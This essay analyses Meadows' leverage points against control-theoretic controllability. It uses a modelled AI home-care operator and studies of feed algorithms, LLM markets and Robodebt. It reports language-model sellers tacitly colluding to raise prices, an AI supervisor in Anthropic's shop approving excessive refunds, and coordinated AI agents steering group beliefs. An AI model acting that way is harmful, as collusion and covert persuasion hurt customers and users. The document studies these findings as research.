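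This is a good defence of the twelve categories, but it gives up the ranking, which many people who use the list rely on. *Systems Thinking as a Framework for Analyzing Commercial Determinants of Health* says that the tangible elements of a system are often the least effective place to act, citing only Meadows. Dorninger and colleagues want researchers to address deep leverage points much more directly. Both are predictions about what works. Among designers who use the idea, Murphy (2022) argues in *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?* that their field still needs a theory of leverage, and Laven (2025), in *A Tale of Two Conceptual Tools*, finds little work in a neighbouring area of design on which points of intervention are effective.

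The list could be tested even if it serves only as a prompt for ideas. Researchers could give some planning groups the list in Meadows' order, some the same twelve places in random order, and some no list. They could then have independent judges score the proposals or, better still, test them in a simulation of the system. If the random order worked as well as Meadows' order, any advantage over having no list would come from the categories rather than their ranking.

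### A trial of the ordering

A trial of the ranking itself would need many similar places with a common problem. The Australian obesity projects suggest this is possible. Two of them randomly assigned communities to start in the first year or the second, so the late starters could serve as a comparison. But each community chose its own mix of actions, so the trials can show whether the whole package worked, not which level of action worked.

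Suppose researchers recruited 120 towns and gave each the same budget to reduce household electricity use. They would randomly assign 20 towns to each of six approaches: a subsidy, a shorter delay between use and bill, a visible meter, a new building rule, a new goal for the local utility, and a campaign to change how residents think about energy. Each town would write down its plan before starting. Coders who didn't know the results would place the plans on the list, and the researchers would publish how often the coders agreed. Every attempt would count, including those the town council blocked. After ten years, the researchers would compare electricity saved per dollar and per hour of staff time.

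This would separate the size of an effect from the difficulty of achieving it, which Meadows' ranking mixes together. For example, it could show that an approach saves a lot where towns adopt it, but that few towns manage to. Some towns should also try two approaches at once, because Meadows argues that the upper places matter because they shape the lower ones. If she is right, a subsidy should achieve more in a town whose utility has a new goal than in one whose utility still aims to sell as much power as possible.

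Such a trial could probably settle the order of the middle places on the list, but it would work less well for the top ones. If a campaign to change a paradigm has a 5% chance of success, there is a 36% chance that it would fail in all of 20 towns, and the researchers would learn very little about the effects of success. New ways of thinking also spread between towns, which would spoil the comparison. Historians may have to study the top places instead, by listing the new goals that parties, companies and ministries announced in some period and tracking what happened to all of them, including those since forgotten.

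## What do the two methods say about the same AI-run service?

Testing Meadows' ranking of leverage points in real towns would take ten years, but a model with two equations is enough to produce a conflict between her ranking and the controllability rank test.

Suppose an AI operator runs a city's home-care service. Let y be the care that residents receive, z the care that the operator's allocation pays for, and h the extra care that the city council pays for with earmarked money, all in thousands of hours a week. With time in months,

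y' = −y + z + h

z' = k(r − y)

In the first equation, care moves towards the level that the funding can sustain and closes about 63% of the gap in a month. In the second, the operator raises its allocation while care is below the target r and cuts it while care is above r. With k = 0.5 a month, the operator adds 5 units a month when care is 10 below target. The model is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from a real service.

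At the start, the target r is 100, the council pays nothing, and care and allocation are both 100. The council wants 110. It can pay for ten units itself or, if it has access to the target, raise it to 110.

### Two inputs with the same rank

The state is (y, z). The council's money directly affects only care, so B is (1, 0) and AB is (−1, −k). The determinant is −k, so the rank is 2 whenever k is not zero, and the council can in principle steer care and allocation to any combination with money alone. If the council sets r instead, B is (0, k) and AB is (k, 0), which also gives rank 2, so the two inputs are equally good by this test.

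Setting both rates of change to zero gives the lasting effects. The second equation then gives y = r, whatever h is, and the first gives z = r − h. If the council permanently pays for ten units, the operator eventually cuts its own allocation by ten, so the council is paying for care that the operator used to fund. Raising r by ten, by contrast, raises care by ten.

| Months after the change | Extra care from ten units of money, k = 0.5 | Extra care from raising r by ten, k = 0.5 | Extra care from ten units of money, k = 0 |
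|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The money works faster at first, and its effect peaks at 6.4 extra units after about seven weeks. Over the whole episode, residents gain h/k = 20 unit-months of care, equivalent to ten extra units for two months. If the council later stops paying, residents lose the same amount while the operator rebuilds its allocation, so a temporary grant adds no care overall, however long it runs.

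Someone who consulted Meadows' list would have correctly chosen to change the operator's target, which is a goal, in third place, over earmarking money, which is a number, in twelfth. But the list doesn't include the size of each effect, so the council couldn't have learned from it that the money would achieve nothing in the long run, or that the new target would take longer to work. Using the list also presupposes that the council can change the target. If a vendor sets r and the contract gives the council no say, the council has to renegotiate the contract first. A stricter reader might add that r is a number too, like a thermostat setting, and belongs in twelfth place beside the money.

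### Integral action

The operator doesn't need to detect the council's money, let alone object to it. Its allocation is a running total of past gaps between target and result:

z(t) = z(0) + k ∫ (r − y) dt

Control engineers call this integral action. Åström and Murray's *Feedback Systems* (2020) gives a short proof that if the controller's output and the error both settle at constant values, the error must settle at zero. Otherwise, the error's running total would keep growing, so the output couldn't be constant. The proof requires the system to settle, but not to be linear.

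A rule that responds only to the present gap, like the bather's habit with the hot tap, is weaker. If the operator set its allocation at 100 + K(r − y), the council's money would keep 1/(1 + K) of its effect. With K at 1, 2 and 5, it would keep a half, a third and a sixth. Åström and Murray find the same fractions for the error left under proportional control. The operator could shrink the council's influence by raising K but could never remove it.

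Integral action is also common. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong in which 94.4% of controllers used only a proportional and an integral term. It can also arise without anyone choosing it, because some systems have integration built in. The lecture slides *Integral action* give the example of a motor whose shaft angle accumulates as it turns. Staff accumulate in the same way, so an AI system that hires carers in proportion to the shortfall, and lets them go only when there is a surplus, has integral action.

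The same property is a good reason to want such an operator. If sickness among carers permanently removed ten units of care, the operator would restore all ten without having to identify the cause. The council's money enters the first equation at the same point as the sickness, with the opposite sign, so the operator cancels both. Weakening the correction to protect the grant would leave residents more exposed to the next shock.

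One solution is to tell the operator about the money. If each unit of earmarked care automatically raises the target by one unit, care settles at 110 and the operator's allocation returns to 100. On Meadows' list, this is an information flow (sixth place) backed by a rule (fifth). Someone still needs access to r, but only once, to write the rule.

### Holding care above the target

Without access to r, the council can still keep care at 110 for a while by paying more each month. The operator registers a surplus of ten and cuts five units a month, so after an initial burst to lift care to 110 the council has to pay

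h = 10 + 5t

If the council's budget stops at 30, it reaches that limit after four months. Care is then 110 and the operator's allocation is 80, a combination the council was certain to be able to reach according to the rank test. If the council keeps paying 30, care falls back to 100 within five months. If it stops paying, care drops to about 86 two months later, because the operator has cut 20 units and takes time to restore them.

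Reaching 110 for four months may still be worthwhile. Buiter and Gersovitz, in *Issues in Controllability and the Theory of Economic Policy*, argue that being able to reach a target state can matter economically even if nobody can maintain it. A council that expects a three-month heatwave might gladly pay for extra care now and accept less in the autumn. But the rank test would mislead a council that wants a permanent improvement, because passing it doesn't show that the service can stay at the target.

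A richer council could eventually recover its influence by replacing the operator's entire contribution. After 20 months it would be paying for 110 units and the operator for none. The allocation can't go below zero, so the operator would have nothing left to cut, and the council's 110 units of money would hold care at 110 indefinitely. Åström and Murray describe the general case, in which a controller reaches the limit of what it can do and the feedback loop is broken.

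This success carries a risk that engineers call windup. If the operator keeps adding up the surplus even though its allocation is already zero, the running total stands at −30 after six more months. If the council's money then ends, the operator funds nothing for another six weeks while the total climbs back to zero, and care falls to about 20. If the operator had stopped counting at zero, care would fall only to about 36. The standard remedy feeds the difference between the commanded and the actual output back into the running total, which keeps the total close to the limit.

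### Switching the correction off

If k is zero, the operator's allocation stays at 100 whatever happens. AB becomes (−1, 0), a multiple of B, so the rank falls from 2 to 1 and the system is no longer controllable. Yet the lasting effect of the council's money rises from 0 to 1 (last column of the table).

The two measures move in opposite directions because the rank test counts the operator's allocation as one of two things to steer. While k is above zero, the council can steer the allocation by spending money until the operator withdraws its own. With constant payments, it can hold the allocation at any level but care at only one. Setting k to zero reverses this, so the council can choose the level of care but not the allocation, which is what residents would prefer.

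(Feedback through an input that people hold leaves the rank unchanged, but here the feedback runs through the operator's allocation, which the council doesn't hold.)

Lasting effect can also mislead when k is very small. At k = 0.01, the rank is 2 and the lasting effect of the money is exactly zero, but ten units of money would still provide nine units of extra care after a year and five after nearly six years. A council that faces an election in four years could reasonably ignore the fact that the effect eventually disappears. Both the rank and the lasting effect need to be reported with a time scale, which here is roughly 1/k months.

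### When the council also has a target

Economists studying governments and central banks met the same problem. Jan Tinbergen's rule, from the early 1950s, is that a policymaker needs as many independent instruments as targets to hit every target. Di Bartolomeo, Hughes Hallett and Acocella (2008), in *Policy Games, Policy Neutrality and Tinbergen Controllability under Rational Expectations*, apply the rule to several policymakers who each minimise the squared distance from their own targets. If exactly one of them satisfies the rule, the others' policies have no effect on the targets they share with it. The AI operator satisfies the rule because it has one instrument and one target, while a council with several aims and one budget does not.

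Di Bartolomeo and colleagues also prove that if two policymakers satisfy the rule and want different values for a shared target, no Nash equilibrium exists. Suppose the council in the home-care model copies the operator and raises its payments by half a unit a month for every unit by which care falls short of 110. Care settles at 105, halfway between the two targets, but the council's payments keep rising by 2.5 units a month and the operator's allocation keeps falling by as much, until the council reaches its limit of 30 after about eleven months. Di Bartolomeo, Acocella and Hughes Hallett (2005), in *Dynamic Controllability with Overlapping targets*, had already reached a similar conclusion for games in which the players respond to each other as they go.

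The conclusion changes if using an instrument is costly, because keeping the cost down then counts as an extra target and the policymaker no longer has enough instruments. A designer could use this. Suppose the operator also has to bring its allocation back towards its usual level of 100, at rate c:

z' = k(r − y) − c(z − 100)

The council's money now keeps c/(c + k) of its effect. If c = k, it keeps half, but half of any permanent shock also remains, and a change in the target produces only half the intended change.

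### The control theorist's measure

A control theorist would object that nobody should use the rank test to find out whether money has a lasting effect. The right measure is the steady-state gain, which for a stable system with output y = Cx is

−C A⁻¹ B

With k = 0.5 this gives 0 for the council's money and 1 for the target, as above. The lecture notes *Control Design for Set Point Tracking* turn the idea into a test. With as many inputs as outputs, a controller can bring the outputs to any constant level and keep them there only if the matrix with A and B in its top rows and C and 0 in its bottom row has an inverse. For the council's money, the rows are

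(−1, 1, 1)

(−k, 0, 0)

(1, 0, 0)

The second row is −k times the third, so the matrix has no inverse and the council can't hold care at a level it chooses. For the target, the determinant is k, so the council can hold care at a chosen level. The notes include an example that passes the rank test but has a steady-state gain of zero. It has the same equations as a weight on a frictionless spring, with velocity as the output. Under a constant force, the weight swings around a new resting position, so its velocity averages zero however strong the force is.

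I think this reply successfully defends control theory. The matrix fails for every value of k, so an analyst only needs to know that the operator keeps adjusting until the gap is gone, not how fast it does so. But the reply doesn't justify drawing a network of an institution, counting driver nodes and stopping there. Someone who did that would wrongly conclude that the council's money controls the whole service.

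### A target that follows results

So far the target has stayed where people put it. Many organisations instead revise targets in the light of recent results, and an AI operator might do so automatically. Suppose the target drifts towards the care actually delivered, at rate m:

r' = m(y − r)

The operator's allocation and the target now respond to the same gap in opposite directions. Multiplying the equation for z by m and the equation for r by k, then adding, gives

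m z' + k r' = 0

So mz + kr changes only when someone edits the target, and its value determines where care, allocation and target settle. If the council raises the target r by ten once, mz + kr rises by 10k. Care, allocation and target end up equal, so each has risen by 10k/(k + m). If the council instead pays for ten units permanently, care and target end up equal, the allocation ends up ten units below them, and care has risen by 10m/(k + m).

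With k = m, the edit and the money each keep half their effect and add five units of care. The target drifts toward the current level of care while the operator is still correcting. This restores some of the money's influence, because the operator hasn't yet cancelled the whole increase, and reduces the edit's, because the operator hasn't yet caught up with the new target. A council that knows both rates can compensate by raising the target by 20, but one that doesn't know about the drift will probably conclude that its edit was too small or that the operator ignored it.

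| Operator | Rank from the council's money | Lasting effect of a unit of money | Lasting effect of a one-unit edit of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects towards a fixed target | 2 of 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Doesn't correct (k = 0) | 1 of 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrects towards a drifting target (k = m) | 2 of 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The system has three state variables, so it needs rank 3 to pass, but the council's money gives only rank 2 because it can't change mz + kr. The system therefore fails the rank test when money has some lasting effect and passes when it has none. A test of the wiring alone would pass the system, because it is controllable for almost all link strengths. The failing case is an exception because both rules respond to the gap between r and y, which fixes an exact relation among the entries of A.

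Meadows' order can also reverse. If the operator corrects slowly and the target drifts quickly, with k = 0.1 and m = 0.4 for example, a ten-unit edit of the target eventually adds two units of care, while ten units of money add eight. Her defenders could reasonably answer that the leverage lies in the rule that revises the target, since setting m to zero restores the full effect of an edit. But the council would need to know about the rule and have the authority to change it, and it could not use Meadows' list to work out whether m is large enough to matter.

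### One target, two outcomes

The rank test does better when the council cares about two outcomes. Suppose the service covers a northern and a southern district, each of which receives the same allocation z, and the operator corrects the average of the two towards r:

y₁' = −y₁ + z

y₂' = −y₂ + z

z' = k(r − (y₁ + y₂)/2)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes z and r, so any difference between the districts fades by itself. The rank from r is 2 out of 3. As with the two benefits offices on one budget, no sequence of changes to the target can favour the north, even briefly. The steady-state gains, which are 1 for both districts, show only that a constant change moves them together. The rank test is needed to rule out a timed series of changes. Someone relying on Meadows' list would have no warning of this, because the target is still a goal, in third place on the list.

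Earmarked money can separate the districts, but it leaves the other district with less. If the council pays for ten extra units in the north, the operator cuts the allocation in both districts by five to bring the average back to target. The north ends up five units above 100 and the south five below. Engineers measure this kind of interference with a ratio that the textbook *Multivariable Feedback Control* attributes to Bristol. The ratio is an input's effect on an output when the other loops are open, divided by its effect when those loops hold the other outputs perfectly, as integral action does in the long run. Here, each extra unit the council pays for raises the north's allocation by one unit without the operator's correction and by half a unit with it, so the ratio is 2.

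With access to both inputs, the council can hold the two districts at any pair of levels the budget allows. To give the north 110 and leave the south at 100, it pays for ten units in the north and raises the target for the average to 105. The average then meets the target, so the operator keeps allocating 100 to each district.

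## What has happened when people changed AI-run systems at different places?

The home-care operator follows a one-line rule, so anyone can calculate the effect of changing it. This isn't possible for a social media feed or for a shop run by a language model following a written prompt, so researchers have to change something and watch what happens. Some trials involve real users, some use language models as stand-ins for people, and some study language models that set prices or run a shop.

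### Reordering the feed

A feed algorithm scores posts and shows the highest scores first, so the simplest change is to lower the scores of some posts. This is adjusting a number, which is twelfth on Meadows' list. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, did this with Meta's cooperation around the 2020 US presidential election. For three months they ranked content lower if it came from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning. This content made up 36% of what treated users saw, compared with 54% in the control group. Among the 23,377 participants, the change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party. Most of the content that replaced it came from sources with no clear leaning rather than from opponents. Treated users also engaged at a higher rate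 with the like-minded posts they still saw, which slightly offset the change.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found an effect from a change of numbers on X, formerly Twitter, although Meadows would expect this kind of change to have a weak result. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which picked out posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some of the 1,256 participants and added more of them for others. Those who saw 91% fewer ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw 23% more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The true warming could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.15 and 4.06 degrees.

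The results may differ because the Facebook trial moved posts according to who they came from, while the X trial moved them according to what they expressed. The list can't explain the difference, because both changes belong in twelfth place. The two results also may not conflict, since Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. If people's warmth scores have a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, the warming on X comes to roughly 0.1 standard deviations, which the Facebook trial could have missed.

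In a third experiment, researchers switched the whole algorithm on or off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Switching it off for people who had been using it had no comparable effect, although this group was three times as large, so even a small effect should have been detectable.

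The probable reason is that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. The accounts a person follows are a stock, with an inflow that the algorithm increases and almost no outflow. Switching the algorithm off stops the inflow but doesn't drain the stock. In control terms, the switch is a one-sided input, like the protected benefits budget. This may also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes, since it tested only switching from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The two groups on X also differed from the start, because one had moved away from the default setting and the other had not.

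Meadows ranks places to intervene in a system but not the direction of the change, so she would give both switches the same rank. Her advice to study the stocks and flows of the particular system would have been more useful to X's users than the ranking.

When companies change their own feeds, the effect can also be smaller than they wanted. Facebook has changed its ranking several times in favour of personal posts, and in 2021 it explicitly reduced the visibility of political news. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates that the volume of political posts people saw changed by less than 1%.

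### Cutting a loop on a simulated platform

Few researchers can rebuild a real platform, so *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reports on a small one built for the study. Its 500 users were language models, each with a personality based on American survey data, and they could post, repost and follow each other. The users soon sorted themselves by party, and a small elite gained most of the followers. The Gini coefficient for followers was 0.83, where 0 means that everyone has the same number and 1 means that one user has them all.

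Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, running each five times. Two hid information, either follower and repost counts or users' biographies, and had little effect on the network. Showing more posts from political opponents also had little effect. Putting recommended posts in chronological order reduced inequality the most, because it cut a positive feedback loop in which popular posts became more visible and therefore more popular. The Gini coefficient for followers fell to 0.51, and the most popular user had 56 followers on average instead of 203.

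This supports Meadows' advice to slow runaway positive feedback loops, though she ranks information flows one place higher. The comparison is slightly biased against information flows, because her examples add information that people lacked, whereas these changes removed it.

The list ranks changes only by effectiveness, so it can't show that a change helps with one problem and worsens another. Showing posts in chronological order strengthened the link between extreme views and popularity. An algorithm that favoured empathetic and well-reasoned posts weakened this link and slightly increased contact between the parties, but it also concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts.

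Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the underlying problem is how reposts build the network. A repost introduces an account to new people, some of whom follow it and repost its posts in turn. They suggest that reform may require rethinking this design. That would be a change higher on the list, but they didn't test one. They describe their results as upper bounds because they made each change more extreme than a real company would. But the four changes to recommendations affected only half of each timeline, and the other half still came from accounts the user followed.

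Language models may also behave differently from the people they imitate. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares three ways to get 13,835 simulated users to engage with verified news. Moving news up the feed worked better than adding more of it or attaching a celebrity's name. The paper checks only the addition of news against an experiment with people, where the effects ran in the same direction. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) also finds that chronological feeds spread attention more evenly. In its model, engagement falls on average but rises in about a third of the months, so a company that tried the change for one month could draw the wrong conclusion.

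### The same goal in different words

Goals rank third on Meadows' list, and an AI agent's goal is often a sentence that someone can edit in a minute. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of language models set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. Every seller's top priority was to maximise long-run profit. One version of the prompt also included a reminder to do nothing that would undermine profitability, while the other included a statement that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

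Each version was tested in 21 runs, and both sellers in a run used the same version. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, where total profits came close to what a single owner of both firms could have earned. Fish and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than the GPT-4 they used in their main experiment.

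To find out why, Fish and colleagues read the notes that each seller wrote to itself between periods. Sellers with the first prompt wrote more often about avoiding a price war. The researchers then rewound the runs and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about this, and that seller's prices rose. So the notes helped cause the high prices.

Someone using Meadows' list would probably have predicted no difference in behavior between sellers given the two prompts, since the goal is the same. The second prompt adds a piece of information, but sellers given the first prompt could already state it when asked. The closest match on the list for the difference between the prompts may be a paradigm, meaning a seller's basic view of what competition is like. Meadows conceded that whole societies resist a new paradigm, but a company that runs a thousand copies of one seller can edit all their prompts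 at once.

But prompts don't always have this much influence. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees had versions of the company's AI model, Claude, buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents made 186 deals without consulting anyone. Some employees had asked for hard bargaining and others for friendliness. Aggressive instructions didn't significantly affect whether an item sold, or its price once the analysis adjusted for those sellers' higher asking prices.

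Changing the model had more effect than changing the instructions. Anthropic ran four copies of the market, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A change of model looks like replacing one politician with another, which Meadows puts in twelfth place, but her reasoning assumes that the newcomer is about as capable as the person replaced.

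The difference between the two experiments might come from repetition. When two sellers react to each other for 300 periods, a slight caution about price wars can lead to lasting high prices, whereas haggling over a bicycle ends after a few messages. Nobody has tested this explanation, and a market of 69 people could easily be too small to reveal a moderate effect of instructions.

### Bans, fines and checklists

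If a sentence in a prompt can raise prices, a regulator might try to lower them with another. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market with two firms and two goods. Each firm's language model decides how much of each good to produce, and prices fall as total output rises. The firms can collude without communicating if each leaves one good to the other.

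The firms operated under three regimes. The first had no restrictions. The second added a written ban on collusion to the firms' prompts. In the third, a program watched the public market data and moved suspicious firms through fixed steps, from a warning to a fine to suspension, with ways back for firms that behaved. Each regime had 90 runs, spread over six combinations of models. Severe collusion appeared in 45 of the runs without restrictions and in five (5.6%) of those with enforcement. The written ban brought no reliable improvement.

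Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from collusion, p is the chance that the evidence triggers a sanction, and S is the expected loss if it does. If collusion brings in an extra 100 a round and the chance of a sanction is one in four, the sanction has to cost at least 400. For a firm that cares only about profit, a ban without enforcement sets S to zero.

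The ban and the enforcement regime both count as rules, which rank fifth on Meadows's list. Enforcement adds a negative feedback loop, which ranks eighth, and a fine, whose size is a number and so ranks twelfth. Meadows might well say, reasonably, that a ban nobody enforces was never a rule, but a reformer who has correctly chosen to change the rules would then still need to get the loop and the size of the fine right.

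The size of the improvement may be overstated, because the program looked for signs that firms had divided the market and the collusion score measured the same thing. Firms could have learned to produce both goods while keeping output low and prices high. They also received a notice about their standing each round, so the experiment changed information and rules together.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested procedures and supervision in a real shop. A version of Claude called Claudius sold snacks and other goods to Anthropic's staff and lost money in the first phase. For the second phase, Anthropic required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, showed it what it had paid for each item, and gave it a supervisor, another AI agent called the CEO. The shop's loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the procedures among the most useful changes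 and thinks the CEO may have been a hindrance.

The CEO set sales targets and ruled on requests for special treatment. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up the full price. The CEO also approved lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused. As with the home-care operator, pressure in one place led to an opposing change elsewhere, but here the supervising CEO made that change itself. The CEO ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had the same weaknesses.

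A checklist did more than a new source of goals, but this may not count against Meadows, because the goal had hardly changed. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the original prompt, which already told Claudius to make a profit, so the CEO's targets were closer to what Meadows calls numbers than to a new goal. Anthropic suspects that the trouble came from the models' training to be helpful, which made them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the goal that governed the shop came from the training, which Anthropic didn't redo for shopkeeping. The evidence is also weak because the shop had no control group and Claudius moved to newer models during the same period.

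### Robodebt

The best-known public system that someone has examined with Meadows' list is Robodebt, an automated scheme that Australia's government used from 2016 to 2020 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. It was simpler than any of the systems above and used data matching and averages, not a language model. *Where to intervene?*, a textbook chapter from Queensland University of Technology, describes how the scheme spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had declared.

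Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her income averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year. The scheme would count that $1,000 as undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefits, although she earned nothing in those fortnights.

Caseworkers no longer checked such results, and recipients had to prove they didn't owe the money. Officials ignored legal warnings or failed to pass them on, and treated complaints as isolated cases. The scheme ended only after legal action, and a Royal Commission later found it unlawful.

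QUT goes through Robodebt place by place, from debt thresholds to the belief that welfare recipients are likely to cheat. It concludes that the scheme failed because it concentrated on low-impact changes, such as automation and efficiency, and ignored feedback loops, goals and paradigms. But by QUT's own account, the government changed a rule (the burden of proof), weakened the feedback loops that corrected errors, and put revenue ahead of accurate payments. These were powerful changes in the wrong direction, as Forrester warned could happen. The list helps describe what went wrong, but QUT applied it after the scheme had collapsed. In 2015, an official could have classed the same proposal as a change to numbers, because it was a cheaper way to calculate debts.

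A controllability analysis would have missed the problem for a different reason. Ministers had all the inputs they needed. They could change the thresholds, restore the checks or stop the scheme, while recipients could only contest their own debts, one at a time.

### What a rank test would need

None of the trials so far provides the matrices A and B that a rank test requires. The state of the platform X would have to include every user's list of followed accounts. The sellers' state includes pages of notes, and the difference between their two prompts isn't a quantity that anyone can raise or lower. Researchers could fit a linear model to the prices near a steady level, but it would describe only one pair of AI models with one pair of prompts.

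Some theory exists for single language models. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) treats a model's internal activity as a system to steer with feedback, and notes that existing proofs of controllability rest on strong assumptions. Nobody appears to have published a rank test for groups of language-model agents.

The natural place to start would be an equation that *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) gives for groups whose members move towards agreement:

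x' = −Lx

Here x lists the agents' opinions as numbers, and L records who influences whom and how strongly. If 24 agents all influence each other equally and one of them receives an input, the other 23 respond identically, so the rank is 2 out of 24. Reaching every combination of opinions would require inputs to 23 agents. If the strengths of the links vary at random, one input is enough. This is the same dispute as the one over equal rates of fading, and both results hold regardless of which language model the agents run on.

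Experiments suggest that the model matters a lot. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of identical agents, usually 24, play a naming game. Randomly paired agents each chose a letter and scored points if their letters matched. Every group settled on a shared letter. The researchers then added committed agents who always used a different letter, and measured how many it took to convert the rest.

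With Llama 3 (70B), one committed agent in a group of 48 (2%) could be enough to make the group abandon the letter it had adopted. With the older Llama 2 (70B), it could take 16 agents in 24 (67%). Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%. Among the AI agents, the threshold also depended on which letter the group had adopted, even when a single agent with no memory of earlier rounds had no preference between the two. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned one letter without any committed agents.

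All these groups had the same pattern of contacts, so a count of driver nodes couldn't have distinguished them. The count also sets too high a standard, since a campaigner needs only to move the agents from one shared convention to another. The models are now old, and a letter is a trivial convention, so the wide range of the percentages matters more than their exact values. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) likewise finds that the behaviour of such groups comes from the network and the model together.

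Meadows' list is no better at predicting this difference. A shared convention seems to count as a rule or a paradigm, but nothing in the list suggests that a single agent would change one group's convention while a majority would fail to change another's.

Mathematicians can get more definite answers when they specify the agents' behaviour themselves. *Controlling a Social Network of Individuals with Coevolving Actions and Opinions* (2025) calculates what share of a group someone must control to steer it, in a model of people whose opinions and actions affect each other. Depending on the parameters, controlling opinions can require less than half the group or a large majority. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gives each agent an explicit rule for updating its beliefs, instead of leaving that to the language model, which brings such agents closer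 to this kind of analysis. An institution that built its agents this way would have equations to test, as long as the agents followed the rule.

### Levers in writing on AI governance

Writers on AI governance often talk about levers but seldom mean the ones in Meadows' ranking. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) calls open data practices, wider consultation and regular audits "leverage points" and recommends them partly because they cause little disruption. In Meadows' ranking, however, the most effective changes are the ones societies resist most.

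*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) sorts policies by legal type, such as taxes, bans, disclosure, rights and oversight bodies. It predicts that companies will find ways around regulations and that AI systems will adapt to constraints, so it recommends using several types of policy at once and watching for these responses. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, focus more on when to intervene and what level of risk should trigger action. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) comes closest to Meadows' later views. It describes regulators as participants who can act on an evolving system but can't dictate the results, whereas control theory usually places the controller outside the system.

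Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI's influence that cover much of the list of leverage points. These include mandatory human oversight (a rule), progressive taxes on AI revenue (which would weaken a positive loop) and cultural norms in favour of human agency (close to a paradigm). Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, wherever they fall on the list, because limiting AI often means giving up something valuable and countries would have to coordinate under growing pressure.

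### Who could reach the lever

In *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie and Punj (2025) used questionnaires to ask decision-makers in government, business, universities and civil society what power they hold over how their institutions use AI. The trials above differ more clearly on that question than in their places on Meadows' list.

| What changed | Who could change it | Who had to live with it |
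|---|---|---|
| Scores of like-minded posts on Facebook | Meta | Users |
| Position of hostile posts on X | Users with the browser extension | The same users |
| Algorithmic or chronological feed on X | Users, while X offers the choice | The same users |
| Wording of an AI seller's prompt | The firm | Its customers |
| Fines for colluding AI firms | Whoever runs the market | The firms |
| Model that bargains for a person | Anthropic | The participants |
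| Burden of proof in Robodebt | The Australian government | Welfare recipients |

Piccardi and colleagues didn't need X's permission, because their extension reordered the feed in each participant's browser. But they had to ask participants to use X only through its website, so a company could block this method by moving its users to an app. Only the people who ran the system could make most of the other changes.

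Outsiders can also create an input that nobody intended. In simulations reported in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), coordinated AI agents shifted a group's beliefs within a few rounds of discussion. On an open platform, anyone who can pay for enough agents might try this, including people the other users would not have chosen to steer them.

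People may also fail to use a lever because they see no reason to. In Anthropic's market, participants rated the fairness of deals at an average of 4.05 for the stronger model and 4.06 for the weaker one, on a scale where 4 was even-handed. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one. Even if they had been free to switch, many of them would probably have stayed with the weaker model although it was costing them money.
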